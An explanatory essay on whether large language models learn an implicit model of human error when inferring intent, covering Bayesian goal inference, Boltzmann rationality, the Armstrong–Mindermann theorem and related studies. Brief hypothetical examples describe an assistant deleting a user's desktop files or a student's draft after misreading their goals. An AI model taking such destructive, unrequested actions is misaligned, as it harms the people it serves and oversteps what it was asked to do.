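# Do large language models implicitly model human irrationality when inferring intent?

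## Inferring what people want from imperfect behaviour

Inferring intent means working out what a person is trying to achieve from what they literally said or did. For example, deleting every file would satisfy the words "clean up my desktop", but almost everyone who types them wants the files sorted and kept. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, gives this mass deletion as an example of an assistant misunderstanding its task.

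People's words and choices are imperfect evidence of their goals. People mistype, follow habits, hold false beliefs and stop thinking too early. A listener who knows how people go wrong can often still recover the goal. Engineers who want a machine to do the same have usually encoded that knowledge by hand, in an equation for how people choose. Large language models, the neural networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, interpret requests without such an equation. They learn from vast amounts of human text, and the question is whether they have picked up an implicit model of human irrationality from it and use that model to infer intent.

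The answer matters more as assistants begin to act on people's behalf. OpenAI's October 2026 announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, sets the goal of models that understand human intentions and values in situations their instructions do not address. OpenAI describes two opposite ways to fail at this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A model may follow instructions only literally, or it may substitute its own judgment for the person's when it "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". An assistant with no model of human error tends to be too literal, while one with a wrong model, or too much confidence in a right one, tends to be paternalistic.

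### Bayes' rule for goals

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, gives the inference an exact form. For an observer who sees one act and has several possible goals $g$ in mind,

$$P(\text{goal} \mid \text{act}) = \frac{P(\text{act} \mid \text{goal})\,P(\text{goal})}{\sum_{g} P(\text{act} \mid g)\,P(g)}$$

The prior, P(goal), is how likely the goal was before anyone acted. P(act | goal) is the probability that a person with that goal would act this way. The observer multiplies the two and divides by the sum of these products over all the goals. The result is the posterior, the observer's belief about the goal after seeing the act.

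In the desktop example, with invented numbers, one user in a hundred wants an empty desktop and the rest want a tidy one, and users who want it empty are three times as likely to say "clean up". The posterior probability of "delete everything" is then 0.01 × 3 / (0.01 × 3 + 0.99 × 1), or about 3%. A reader who takes "clean up" to mean "empty" is certain of that goal, because they assume that nobody with another goal would have used those words. Literalism is therefore an extreme model of how people behave. Any allowance for human error has to go into P(act | goal).

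### Boltzmann-rational choice

The most common way to fill in that term is Boltzmann-rational choice, a model in which people pick better options more often, but not always. Let $U_g(a)$ be the utility of option $a$ to someone with goal $g$, meaning a number for how well the option serves the goal. Then

$$P(a \mid g) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, U_g(a))}{\sum_{a'} \exp(\beta\, U_g(a'))}$$

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. At β = 0 the person chooses at random. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) notes that the choice becomes deterministic and optimal as β goes to infinity. The name "Boltzmann" comes from physics. *Physics and Financial Economics (1776-2014)* (2014) points out that the formula has the same form as the Boltzmann probability of finding a physical system in a state of a given energy, with utility in place of negative energy. Economists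 call the formula the logit model.

Suppose a traveller books a cheap flight with stops instead of an expensive direct one. The goal may be to save money or to save time, and an observer initially considers these goals equally likely. If the traveller wants to save money, the cheap flight has utility 1 and the direct flight 0, so at β = 1 the probability of booking the cheap flight is e/(e + 1), or 0.73. If the traveller wants to save time, the utilities swap and that probability is 0.27. With equal priors, the posterior for "save money" is 0.73/(0.73 + 0.27), or 0.73. The table repeats the calculation for other values of β, and for an observer who starts with a prior of 0.2 for "save money" because they know that employers pay for most of these tickets.

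| β | Chance of a cheap booking if the goal is to save money | Chance of a cheap booking if the goal is to save time | Posterior for "save money" from a prior of 0.5 | Posterior for "save money" from a prior of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.83 |

At β = 0 the booking carries no information, so the observer keeps the prior. The last column shows how much the inference can depend on β. Given the same booking, the observer who starts with a one-in-five probability of "save money" still favours "save time" at β = 1 but strongly favours "save money" at β = 3.

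Choices alone cannot determine the rationality parameter β. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) shows that multiplying every utility by a constant and dividing β by the same constant leaves all choice probabilities unchanged. A traveller who cares mildly and chooses reliably therefore looks exactly like one who cares a great deal and chooses carelessly. This result is related to a more general theorem that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes.

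There are still principled grounds for using the formula. The same paper derives it as the only consistent rule under three conditions. The most demanding is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that the odds between two options not depend on what else is on offer. Near-duplicate options break this condition. If a second cheap flight leaves ten minutes after the first, the formula at β = 1 cuts a time-saving traveller's chance of booking the direct flight from 0.73 to 0.58, but a real traveller who was going to book the direct flight would hardly notice the addition. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* addresses this by grouping similar options, so that the two cheap flights take probability mainly from each other.

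Accounting for habit requires a different change to the formula. *Human Decision-Making under Limited Time* (2016) multiplies each term by the probability that the person would have chosen that option before considering the case at hand. When β is near zero, such a person falls back on routine instead of choosing every option with equal probability. For example, a hurried traveller books their usual airline.

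### Four reasons why acts mislead

The plain formula has a single β, so it treats every error as noise around the best choice. Real errors have at least four sources, which distort the evidence in different ways.

Some errors are random slips, as when someone who means "do not forward this to Anna" leaves out the "not". OpenAI's 2025 guidance uses a forgotten "not" as an example of when the assistant should lean towards asking before it does anything with serious consequences. Random slips don't consistently lean in one direction, so a few more messages from the same person will usually reveal them.

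A systematic bias, unlike random noise, pushes choices in a particular direction. Many people buy lottery tickets and also insure their phones. In *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) restate a pattern that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described in 1979, in which people seek risk when a gain is improbable and avoid it when a loss is improbable. An observer who expects people to maximise their average winnings, with some random error, has to conclude from the ticket that the buyer enjoys risk and from the insurance that the same buyer dislikes it.

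False beliefs can obscure what a person wants, even when the person reasons soundly from them. Ho and Griffiths (2021), in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models*, give the example of a person who wants a burger, believes there is a burger joint down the street, and walks there. If the place closed last week, an observer who assumes the walker knew this will look for some other purpose. The same problem occurs with requests. In an exchange on a programming blog, *Are You Solving the Right Problem?* (2020), someone asks how to get the last three letters of a filename. The person wants the file extension, but extensions need not have three letters, so a correct answer to the question would fail on a file ending in ".jpeg".

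Limited planning is the hardest of the four to detect from behaviour, because a person may act sensibly given an incomplete picture of the situation. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) simulates drivers who attend to only some of the objects on the road and take the best route through that simplified scene. In one scenario, a car that crosses ice slips sideways with probability 0.4 and may hit a parked car, and the best route avoids both patches of ice. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses the first patch and steers around the second, while a driver with a strong tendency crosses both and risks a crash. Standard methods for inferring goals from behaviour assume that people act optimally, plus some noise. An observer who assumes this is likely to conclude that the driver who crosses both patches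 cares little about crashing.

These sources overlap. Ho and Griffiths review work on resource rationality, the idea that people make good use of limited time and attention. On this account, the classic bias of dwelling on extreme outcomes is useful because it makes estimates based on few samples less variable, though it also makes them systematically off. Some biases would then be a form of limited planning.

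Any of the four can make a traveller who wants to save time book the cheap flight. The traveller may have tapped the wrong row, focused on a low headline price and neglected the travel time, wrongly believed that the direct flight had sold out, or not thought ahead to the next morning's meeting. An observer at β = 3 gives "save money" a probability of 0.95 in every case. Later bookings will correct this estimate if the cause was a slip. But if the traveller is biased towards low headline prices, the next two bookings will probably be cheap as well, and the posterior will rise to 0.9999. A lower β only slows this rise, because a cheap booking is evidence for "save money" at any β above zero. The observer has to know which way the traveller errs to recognise that the three bookings are weak evidence about the goal.

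### What human text could teach a model about error

Developers make a language model in two stages. In pretraining, a neural network processes an enormous amount of human text and learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, while an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to improve the predictions. Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers train the network further on conversations, and commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of answers, developers fit a reward function to the comparisons, and the network learns to produce answers that earn a high reward.

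Pretraining text is full of mistakes, and often of other people noticing them. Novels describe characters' false beliefs, and complaints and apologies record both what somebody did and what they had meant to do. In the filename exchange, a helper first gives the command for cutting off three letters, then asks what the questioner really wants, and then explains why the command will not achieve it. A network cannot predict that shift well unless something in it represents the difference between the question and the goal. Such text can help a network learn to predict without anyone labelling the mistakes.

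Liu and colleagues point out that blog posts, news articles and books are edited to remove mistakes and faulty logic, so a model trained on them may overestimate how rationally people behave. On this view, the model would learn more about errors that people write about than about errors they quietly correct or never notice.

Post-training contains a hand-written model of human choice. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains that developers who fit a reward function to comparisons normally assume that raters are Boltzmann-rational, with one fixed β for the noisiness of all their feedback. The paper proposes a lower β for comparisons in which a cognitive bias has probably swayed the rater. This gives those comparisons less weight but does not correct the rater's choice. Both versions model the people who rate answers during training, and neither gives the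 finished assistant a rule for inferring what its users want.

Post-trained assistants can infer more than a speaker literally says. In *When Contextual Inference Fails* (2026), researchers gave GPT, Claude and Gemini models building instructions with details missing. One speaker, Pragmatic Pia, relied on context to fill the gaps. With her, the models chose the sensible completion 98%, 92.4% and 88.8% of the time, respectively, without examples or advice on how to treat a gap. Another speaker, Literal Lisa, often turned out not to mean the sensible completion, but the models still tended to choose it, with some erratic choices. The scores with Pia show that the models can fill in what a competent speaker leaves unsaid, but not that they can allow for a speaker who is mistaken. Because all three models are post-trained, the scores also don't show which stage of training produced this ability.

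### Forward and inverse models

Ho and Griffiths distinguish two kinds of model for understanding people's behaviour. A forward model predicts what a person will do from the person's goals and beliefs. For example, it predicts that someone who wants a burger and believes a certain restaurant sells them will walk there. An inverse model infers goals and beliefs from what the person did, so it would infer from the walk that the person wants a burger. In Bayes' rule, the forward model supplies P(act | goal), and the whole calculation is the inverse model. Psychologists have used this scheme to describe people as well as machines. Banerjee and colleagues cite a 2009 proposal by Baker and colleagues that people understand other minds through Bayesian inference over a model of rational action.

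Engineers would like a ready-made forward model. Ho and Griffiths recount that colleagues ask them for one and that they have to disappoint these colleagues. Expected utility theory, which assumes that people choose the option with the highest probability-weighted utility, applies to any situation but gets human behaviour wrong. The long list of heuristics and biases that psychologists have compiled since the 1970s describes behaviour more accurately, but it is hard to know which will apply in a new setting. Resource rationality aims to be both general and accurate by deriving people's shortcuts from the time and effort that thinking takes. A language model is a different kind of candidate. It can attempt a prediction about almost any situation that someone can describe, but experiments are needed to determine how accurate those predictions are.

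An explicit Bayesian system infers what people want from a model of how they act, so errors in that model cause errors in the inference. For example, an observer who assumes that lottery players calculate their average winnings will misjudge why someone bought a ticket. A trained network may instead learn to infer a likely goal directly from a request, without predicting what people with other goals would have said. Researchers call this amortized inference. Such a network could infer people's goals well even if it predicted their behaviour badly, so the two abilities need separate tests.

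## Why behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes

To interpret a traveller's bookings correctly, an observer has to know how the traveller tends to err. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that watching someone's behaviour, for however long, is not enough to work out both their goal and their errors. They also argued that the usual scientific remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, does not help.

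### Planners and rewards

The theorem concerns inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for recovering a person's goals from their behaviour. A policy π specifies what a person would do in every possible situation. A reward function R represents what the person wants by assigning each act in each situation a number between −1 and 1. A planner p turns a reward function into a policy, so it includes everything about how the person acts on what they want, including every bias. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed behaviour if p(R) = π.

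Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows the agent's policy π perfectly, so watching the agent for longer would add nothing. They show that for any π and any reward function R, some planner turns R into π. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that returns π whatever reward it receives. Any goal is therefore compatible with any behaviour if the observer can assume any theory of the agent's errors.

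Other compatible pairs seem less contrived. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. Then −p applied to −R gives the same policy as p applied to R. Someone who pursues a goal well therefore behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and systematically acts against that desire. Another pair combines a perfectly rational planner with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else. On that account, the person has never made a mistake.

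All five travellers in this table book the cheap flight every time.

| What the traveller wants | How the traveller chooses | What a helpful assistant would book |
|---|---|---|
| To save money | Takes the best option for the goal | The cheap flight |
| To waste money | Takes the worst option for the goal | The most expensive flight |
| To save time | Looks only at the headline price | The direct flight |
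| To do whatever they in fact do | Takes the best option for the goal | Whatever the traveller would have booked |
| Nothing in particular | Acts from reflex | Any flight |

Observing more bookings cannot rule out any of these rows, yet the rows imply different ways to help the person. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues to show how badly an assistant could do as a result. Regret is the gap between what an assistant achieves for a person's true reward and the best it could have achieved. Whatever the assistant does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. Every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour, so the assistant cannot rule that one out.

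Their appendix gives an example from poker. Alice holds two kings, which together with the shared cards give her a full house that only a pair of tens in Bob's hand can beat. She calls instead of folding. If she wants money, she has worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing to him, she has taken his confident play as a sign that he holds the tens. The two goals are exact opposites here, and each comes with a sensible way of estimating Bob's cards. Someone who could inspect Alice's reasoning might see which estimate she used, but only if they knew what the parts of that reasoning stood for. In practice, people would watch her play other hands and soon feel sure of her goal, because they already assume a great deal about how people pursue money and love.

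### Why the simplest explanation is the wrong one

A planner that ignores its reward looks like a cheat, and one would expect Occam's razor, the preference for simple explanations, to remove it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. Let p₀ be the planner that always returns π, paired with a reward of zero everywhere. For every compatible pair (p, R),

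$$K(p_0, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2$$

The first inequality holds because a few lines of code turn a program for π into the planner p₀. The second holds because applying p to R gives π. In any ordinary programming language c₁ and c₂ are small, so the pair in which the person wants nothing is about as simple as any pair can be. Negating both the planner and the reward also takes very little code, so the true pair and its negated version are almost equally simple. We therefore cannot use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

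To show that simplicity favours the wrong answer, one must also show that the pair people would call reasonable is much longer than the minimum. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this, since a proof would require a formal definition of "reasonable". Their main argument is that judgments about rationality contain information that behaviour does not. They cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same acts in systematically different ways. They also cite 1974 work on the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choosing between gambles, in which people disagreed about the rational answer and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. A planner-reward pair that reflects one set of such judgments has to encode them as well as the behaviour.

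The result depends on the programming language. Someone who already knew the true pair could make it the simplest by designing a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for it.

Even if simplicity works well enough in physics, it may not separate people's goals from their mistakes. Physicists split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions, and that split isn't unique either, since a "law" could just list everything that happens. But physicists mostly want predictions, so they don't need a unique split as long as the predictions are good. An assistant does need to separate goals from mistakes, because it could predict every booking perfectly and still not know which flight to recommend.

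Separating goals from mistakes requires what Armstrong and Mindermann call a normative assumption, an assumption about which acts count as mistakes or which goals are likely. Observation alone cannot supply it. They compare their result to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are can establish how they ought to be. People routinely judge each other's goals and errors, and often agree. The theorem applies to them too, so they must share some normative assumptions.

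### Supplying the assumptions by hand

The simplest way around the theorem is to allow only a few planners. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) does this for people who have false beliefs or give in to temptation. Its simulated diners discount a reward d steps away by a factor of 1/(1 + kd). If k is 1 and a step is a day, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the diner takes $100 now. But the same diner values $100 in 30 days at $3.23 and $110 in 31 days at $3.44, and so plans to wait. A "naive" diner does not foresee this change of mind, so it sets out for a vegetarian cafe by the shortest route, passes a donut store and goes in. A "sophisticated" diner foresees it and takes a longer route to avoid the store.

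Evans and colleagues used Bayes' rule to infer goals, beliefs, discount rates and random noise together. Given a diner's three trips, two ending at the donut store and one at the cafe, their program assigned a probability of 0.59 to the diner preferring the cafe. A version that did not model temptation inferred a preference for donuts. Of 50 people who saw the same trips, 54% chose the cafe as the diner's preference. Both figures are close to even, so they show mainly that counting visits is not enough to identify the preference. The program also needs a normative assumption, that the plan made at a distance is the goal and the detour into the store is the mistake. A diner who prefers donuts but sets out for the cafe out of guilt might take the same three trips.

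Limited planning needs a different model because the Boltzmann formula bases the chance of an error on how much worse the other options are, not on how hard the best one is to find. In *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023) instead run a search algorithm and estimate the step at which a person stopped searching, which they call the person's inference budget. MIT News' *To build a better AI helper, start by modeling the irrational behavior* traces the idea to studies of chess, in which stronger players spent more time planning than weaker ones in difficult matches.

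In a maze with five exits, the budget model predicted 44% of simulated agents' next moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. That comparison favours the budget model, which had generated the moves. Tests on human data are more informative, and they include 46,994 rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colours to a listener. A speaker may call a purple patch "blue" because another patch on display is also purple. In this game, the budget is the number of rounds of reasoning about the listener that went into the choice of word. Jacob and colleagues report that their model matched or beat the Boltzmann model across the maze, the colour game and human chess, and that the budgets it inferred tracked players' skill and the difficulty of the task.

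Banerjee and colleagues estimated what drivers fail to notice. They simulated 1,000 drivers with different tendencies to ignore ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and tried to recover these tendencies from 125 short drives each. This worked well for ice and cones but less well for parked cars. The consequences of hitting a parked car were so serious that even drivers inclined to ignore parked cars usually planned around them, which hid the bias. With 215 simulated drivers in real traffic scenes, about 12 minutes of driving per driver was enough to recover the biases.

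Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether an unusual reward could explain the driving instead of the bias. They fitted a standard method that assumes full attention, adding a reward for crossing ice. The fitted driver was more erratic than the original, sometimes missed the destination, and largely avoided one of two ice patches that the original had crossed equally often. Restricting the set of planners and rewards can therefore make some wrong explanations fit badly. But the researchers supplied the rest of the drivers' goals, and their own method also took the goal as known, so it infers errors but not the goals themselves.

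### Learning the errors from data

If hand-written lists of biases are always incomplete, a neural network might learn the planner instead. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated people who moved around small grids in search of rewards. Some were short-sighted, some overconfident and some prone to temptation, and half of the twelve types also chose with random noise. The researchers gave each method 8,000 demonstrations from which to infer what the person wanted. They then planned optimally for the inferred reward and measured how much of the true reward this earned.

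| How the method models the person | Share of the maximum reward earned, on average |
|---|---|
| Assumes optimal choice | 67.0% |
| Assumes Boltzmann-rational choice | 79.7% |
| Learns the planner from 7,000 demonstrations with known goals | 89.5% |
| Learns planner and goals together, starting from an optimal planner | 86.4% |
| Learns planner and goals together, with no such start | 2.6% |

The successful methods get around the theorem by making assumptions. Both assume that a person plans in the same way in similar situations. One also requires examples in which the goal is already known, and the other assumes that people are close to optimal. With neither of these, learning the planner was almost useless for finding the goals. Yet the version that earned 2.6% predicted behaviour better than the version that started from an optimal planner. When Shah and colleagues moved the walls and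 tested predictions of an optimal agent's next moves, the first was right 72.4% of the time and the second 63.6%. Accurate predictions of what people do therefore do not guarantee accurate inferences about what they want.

Learning the biases also had a practical drawback, because the network could only approximate planning. For an optimal agent, inference with an exact planner earned 98.1% of the maximum, compared with about 87% for the learned planners. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the biases, at least with the networks of 2019.

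### What a wrong model costs

Shah and colleagues describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and still misses the deadline. The likely cause is the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long a task will take. An assistant that attributes all behaviour to a desire for immediate pleasure might conclude that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

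Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, measured such errors in inference for several biases. They used simulated people because checking an inference requires knowing the person's real goal, and the theorem implies that an experimenter can't learn that goal from behaviour without making the assumptions under test. When the simulated people were biased and the observer assumed Boltzmann-rational choice, the inference could be worse than ignoring the behaviour and keeping the prior. In one grid, a short-sighted person walks to a nearby reward because they cannot see a larger one further off. The observer takes this as evidence that the nearby reward is almost as good as the larger one.

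A roughly correct model often avoided this. In many cases an observer who knew the type of bias but not its strength did much better than one who assumed Boltzmann-rational choice. Even confusing a limited planning horizon with a steep discount on the future did less harm than ignoring short-sightedness altogether.

Errors can reveal more about a person's goal than good choices do, but this depends on the observer knowing how the person plans. In a driving simulation with four possible goals, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars whatever the goal, so merging revealed almost nothing about the goal. A driver who planned three or five steps ahead left the road to overtake if speed mattered enough, and otherwise merged. The log losses that Chan and colleagues report imply that the observer gave the true goal a geometric mean probability of 25% for the seven-step driver,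 44% for the five-step driver and 50% for the three-step driver.

How accurate does the model have to be? Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, give two answers. In the worst case, a model can be arbitrarily close to the truth in every situation and still lead to a large error in the inferred reward. To prove this, they construct a person who departs from the model only at the exact acts in the observer's data, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Under a condition that rules out such constructions, the expected error has a limit:

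$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde{\theta} - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}\left[ D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde{\pi}) \right]$$

Here θ* is the set of numbers that define the true reward, and θ̃ is the observer's estimate of them. The Kullback–Leibler divergence on the right measures how far the assumed model π̃ is from the person's actual choice probabilities π*. The constant c comes from the condition, which roughly requires that increasing an option's reward never makes someone who already prefers that option stop preferring it. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error in the reward estimate.

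Hong and colleagues tested this with ten people playing Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. A model that assumed near-optimal play therefore gave wrong estimates of where they were trying to land, and the error shrank as the researchers made the model more like the players. This is consistent with the large losses that Chan and colleagues found, because treating a strongly short-sighted person as merely noisy is not a small error. The theorem also still holds, because Hong and colleagues assume that the true model of the person would identify a single reward. In the game, they knew the goal because they had placed the pad.

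### Can text supply the missing assumptions?

Stuart Russell, who co-wrote one of the first papers on inverse reinforcement learning, doubted that the theorem matters in practice. He pointed out that when the world chess champion Garry Kasparov won a game against the computer Deep Blue in 1997, it would have been ridiculous to suppose that he had been trying to lose and had won by mistake. Jacob and colleagues rely on the same common sense when they treat winning as the shared goal of chess players.

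Armstrong agreed about Kasparov, but replied in 2023 that he had tried to lose at chess to his young daughter without making it obvious, and had sometimes failed. So the absurd explanation, that a player is trying to lose, is occasionally right. Context rules it out for Kasparov, a champion playing a public match with a $700,000 prize. But using context requires assumptions about what it means. For example, nothing in the physical makeup of a dollar bill shows that people value it more than Monopoly money.

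Armstrong proposed that language models have learned these assumptions from human text, and that prompts can draw them out. He told GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, that Kasparov had made a slightly inferior queen move against Deep Blue with $700,000 at stake, and asked whether Kasparov really wanted to win. GPT-3 answered that he definitely did. Armstrong then described the same move in a game against Kasparov's young daughter, "who he was trying to encourage to play chess", and GPT-3 answered that Kasparov probably cared more about encouraging her than about winning.

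This is weak evidence, because the prompt about the daughter states the motive. GPT-3 could have answered by repeating that motive, without inferring anything from the move. A better test would describe the opponent, the stakes and the move, but leave out the motive.

The proposal is more convincing than the demonstration of it. Novels, complaints and apologies often record both what people wanted and what they did, so text can serve the same purpose as the demonstrations with known goals that Shah and colleagues used. A network trained on many such passages could learn how goals and actions relate and apply that pattern to new cases.

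This does not escape the theorem, and Armstrong did not say that it does. Writing is behaviour too, so when someone types "I booked the wrong flight", the theorem still allows the reading that they wanted that flight and are lying. A network that only predicts text never has to choose between this reading and the sincere one, because it only needs to learn when people write such sentences. Its answer about what a person wanted is a prediction of what people would write, and the normative assumption enters when someone takes that answer as the truth about the person.

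One could ask the model only what people with various goals would do and apply Bayes' rule to the answers, but this would still require assumptions. They would lie in the predictions about people with other goals, and the theorem that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from mistakes applies to those predictions too. The method does have some appeal, because people describe acts more readily and more completely than goals.

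A model first absorbs assumptions from the people who wrote its training text, and those who wrote more have more influence. If Americans and Indians explain the same act differently, a model trained mostly on American text will tend to give American explanations. Post-training then adds the judgments of developers and raters, partly through the model of human choice built into RLHF. These assumptions are also incomplete. Armstrong and Mindermann note that psychologists discovered many biases only recently and that people are partly blind to their own. A model that learns from what people write may therefore interpret a mistake they haven't noticed as a preference.

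Armstrong added two caveats. First, the model works with descriptions, so a system that acts on its conclusions has to connect the words to the right things in the world. A model may write sensibly about "human flourishing" while the system built on it pursues something else under that name. Second, nobody has defined "human" or "flourishing" for every future situation, so the system would have to extend these concepts as people would. The judgments a model borrows from human writing are most dependable where people have written a lot about similar cases, such as chess matches with large prizes, and offer less guidance about choices that nobody has faced before.

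## What an implicit model of irrationality would be

Armstrong proposed that language models pick up people's assumptions about error from text. If they do, the assumptions are spread over billions of weights, so nobody can look them up the way one can look up β in a Boltzmann model. Testing the proposal requires defining how a model with these assumptions would behave differently from one without them.

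### Inference learned in advance

An explicit program for inferring goals starts from scratch with each new person. Evans and colleagues' program took a grid of possible diners with different tastes, beliefs and discount rates, and computed how likely each was to take the observed route. *More Than Irrational* (2025), which models people whose mistakes come from imperfect memory, instead uses a particle filter, which keeps a set of guesses about the person and reweights them after each action.

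Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, call such algorithms memoryless, because answering the same question twice takes as much work as answering two different ones. They argue that people instead reuse earlier work. For example, most people struggle to make out the dalmatian in a well-known blotchy picture, but recognise it instantly once they have seen it. Reuse also carries old errors forward. In one of their experiments, people judged whether military officers had defected, given what other officers had done. Those who had already answered a simpler question tended to reuse their answer, accurate or not, when answering a harder one.

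Amortized inference reuses earlier work in this way. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, describe it as doing computation up front so that later inference is fast. *Deep Amortized Inference for Probabilistic Programs* (2016) describes a neural-network version, in which an algorithm adjusts the weights until the network's output for each observation is close to the correct posterior. A new case then takes a single pass through the network.

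In that setting, a programmer still writes the model of how observations arise, and the network only learns to invert it. The idea about language models assumes more, because nobody gives them a model of people to invert. They would have to learn both how people err and how to allow for those errors from the same text.

### Why a predictor of text might learn how people err

The case for expecting this comes largely from *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022). Andreas imagines an encyclopedia written by three kinds of author. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and some believe both sets, even where they contradict each other. Each article has one author and no byline. The encyclopedia as a whole is incoherent, but working out which kind of author wrote the beginning of an article helps predict the rest.

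Andreas generated 10,000 such articles and trained a small network to predict them. A simple classifier could identify the author's kind with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state halfway through a new article. When he set the network's starting state to the average for the first kind of author, 89% of what it generated fitted that kind. The network had learned to represent the author's kind without labels in the training data, and that representation influenced what it generated.

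In Andreas's account of ordinary text, a writer with certain beliefs and desires forms an intention, and the intention produces the words. The account allows for false beliefs. Andreas told a GPT-3 model that Pat, who had never seen the demonstration before, was watching someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum chamber. GPT-3 wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, then explained why Pat was wrong. But the account has no separate variable for how a person errs. Two writers with the same beliefs and desires draw their intentions from the same distribution, so their intentions can differ only by chance.

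Adding the missing variable gives the formula that the rest of this question turns on. Let $g$ be a person's goal and $b$ their behaviour type, meaning their way of turning goals into acts, such as deliberating, taking the default or planning one step ahead. If $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is what comes next, then

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{g,\,b} P(y \mid x, g, b)\,P(g, b \mid x), \qquad P(g, b \mid x) \propto P(x \mid g, b)\,P(g, b)$$

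The first part averages the predictions for every combination of goal and behaviour type, weighted by how probable each combination now is. The second part applies Bayes' rule to goals and behaviour types together. A fuller version would also sum over beliefs. The sum is standard. *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) takes it over computer programs instead of people, and Xie and colleagues' theory of in-context learning has the same form.

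Training pushes a network towards this average. The usual training penalty, log loss, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the text that actually followed. Genewein, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, set out the argument, which builds on Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*. If $q$ is the network's distribution over texts and $P$ is the true mixture, the network's expected extra penalty is

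$$\mathbb{E}\left[-\log q(x)\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[-\log P(x)\right] = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, q) \;\ge\; 0$$

The extra penalty is zero only when $q$ equals $P$. A network that reaches this minimum therefore predicts exactly as if it had inferred the hidden variables and averaged over them. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) points out that the network needs no labels for these variables.

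There are two gaps between this result and a real language model. The first, which Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, is that a model may be too small, have too little data, stop training short of the minimum, or face prompts unlike anything in its training. The second, which matters more here, is that the result determines what the network predicts but not how it divides people into goals and behaviour types. By Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, a mixture of people who want things and pursue them well predicts the same acts as a mixture of people who want the opposite and act against their own goals. Andreas also warns that systems which learn hidden variables without labels often settle on wrong ones. He suggests that even a few documents annotated with their authors' beliefs and goals might help. Complaints and apologies already supply roughly this information.

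A language model has an implicit model of human irrationality if it meets three conditions. First, its answers about what a person wants vary with the person's acts and circumstances roughly as the sum over goals and behaviour types would. Second, those types match how people actually err. Third, nobody wrote the types into the model. Pretraining can be credited with this only if the same pattern is present before post-training.

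### A test with a preselected flight

Suppose a traveller books an expensive direct flight that the booking site had preselected. Travellers are equally likely to want to save money or to save time. Of all travellers, 60% deliberate and 40% take the default. Deliberators book the expensive flight with probability 0.1 if they want to save money and 0.9 if they want to save time. Default-takers book the preselected flight with probability 0.9, regardless of their goal. These numbers are invented, and the table gives the results for both possible preselections.

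| Goal | Behaviour type | Prior | Posterior if the expensive flight was preselected | Posterior if the cheap flight was preselected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save money | Deliberates | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Save money | Takes the default | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.06 |
| Save time | Deliberates | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Save time | Takes the default | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.06 |

Adding the first two rows gives a posterior for "save money" of 0.32 if the site had preselected the expensive flight and 0.15 if it had preselected the cheap one. The traveller booked the same flight in both cases, but in the second they went against the default, so the booking is better evidence of what they want.

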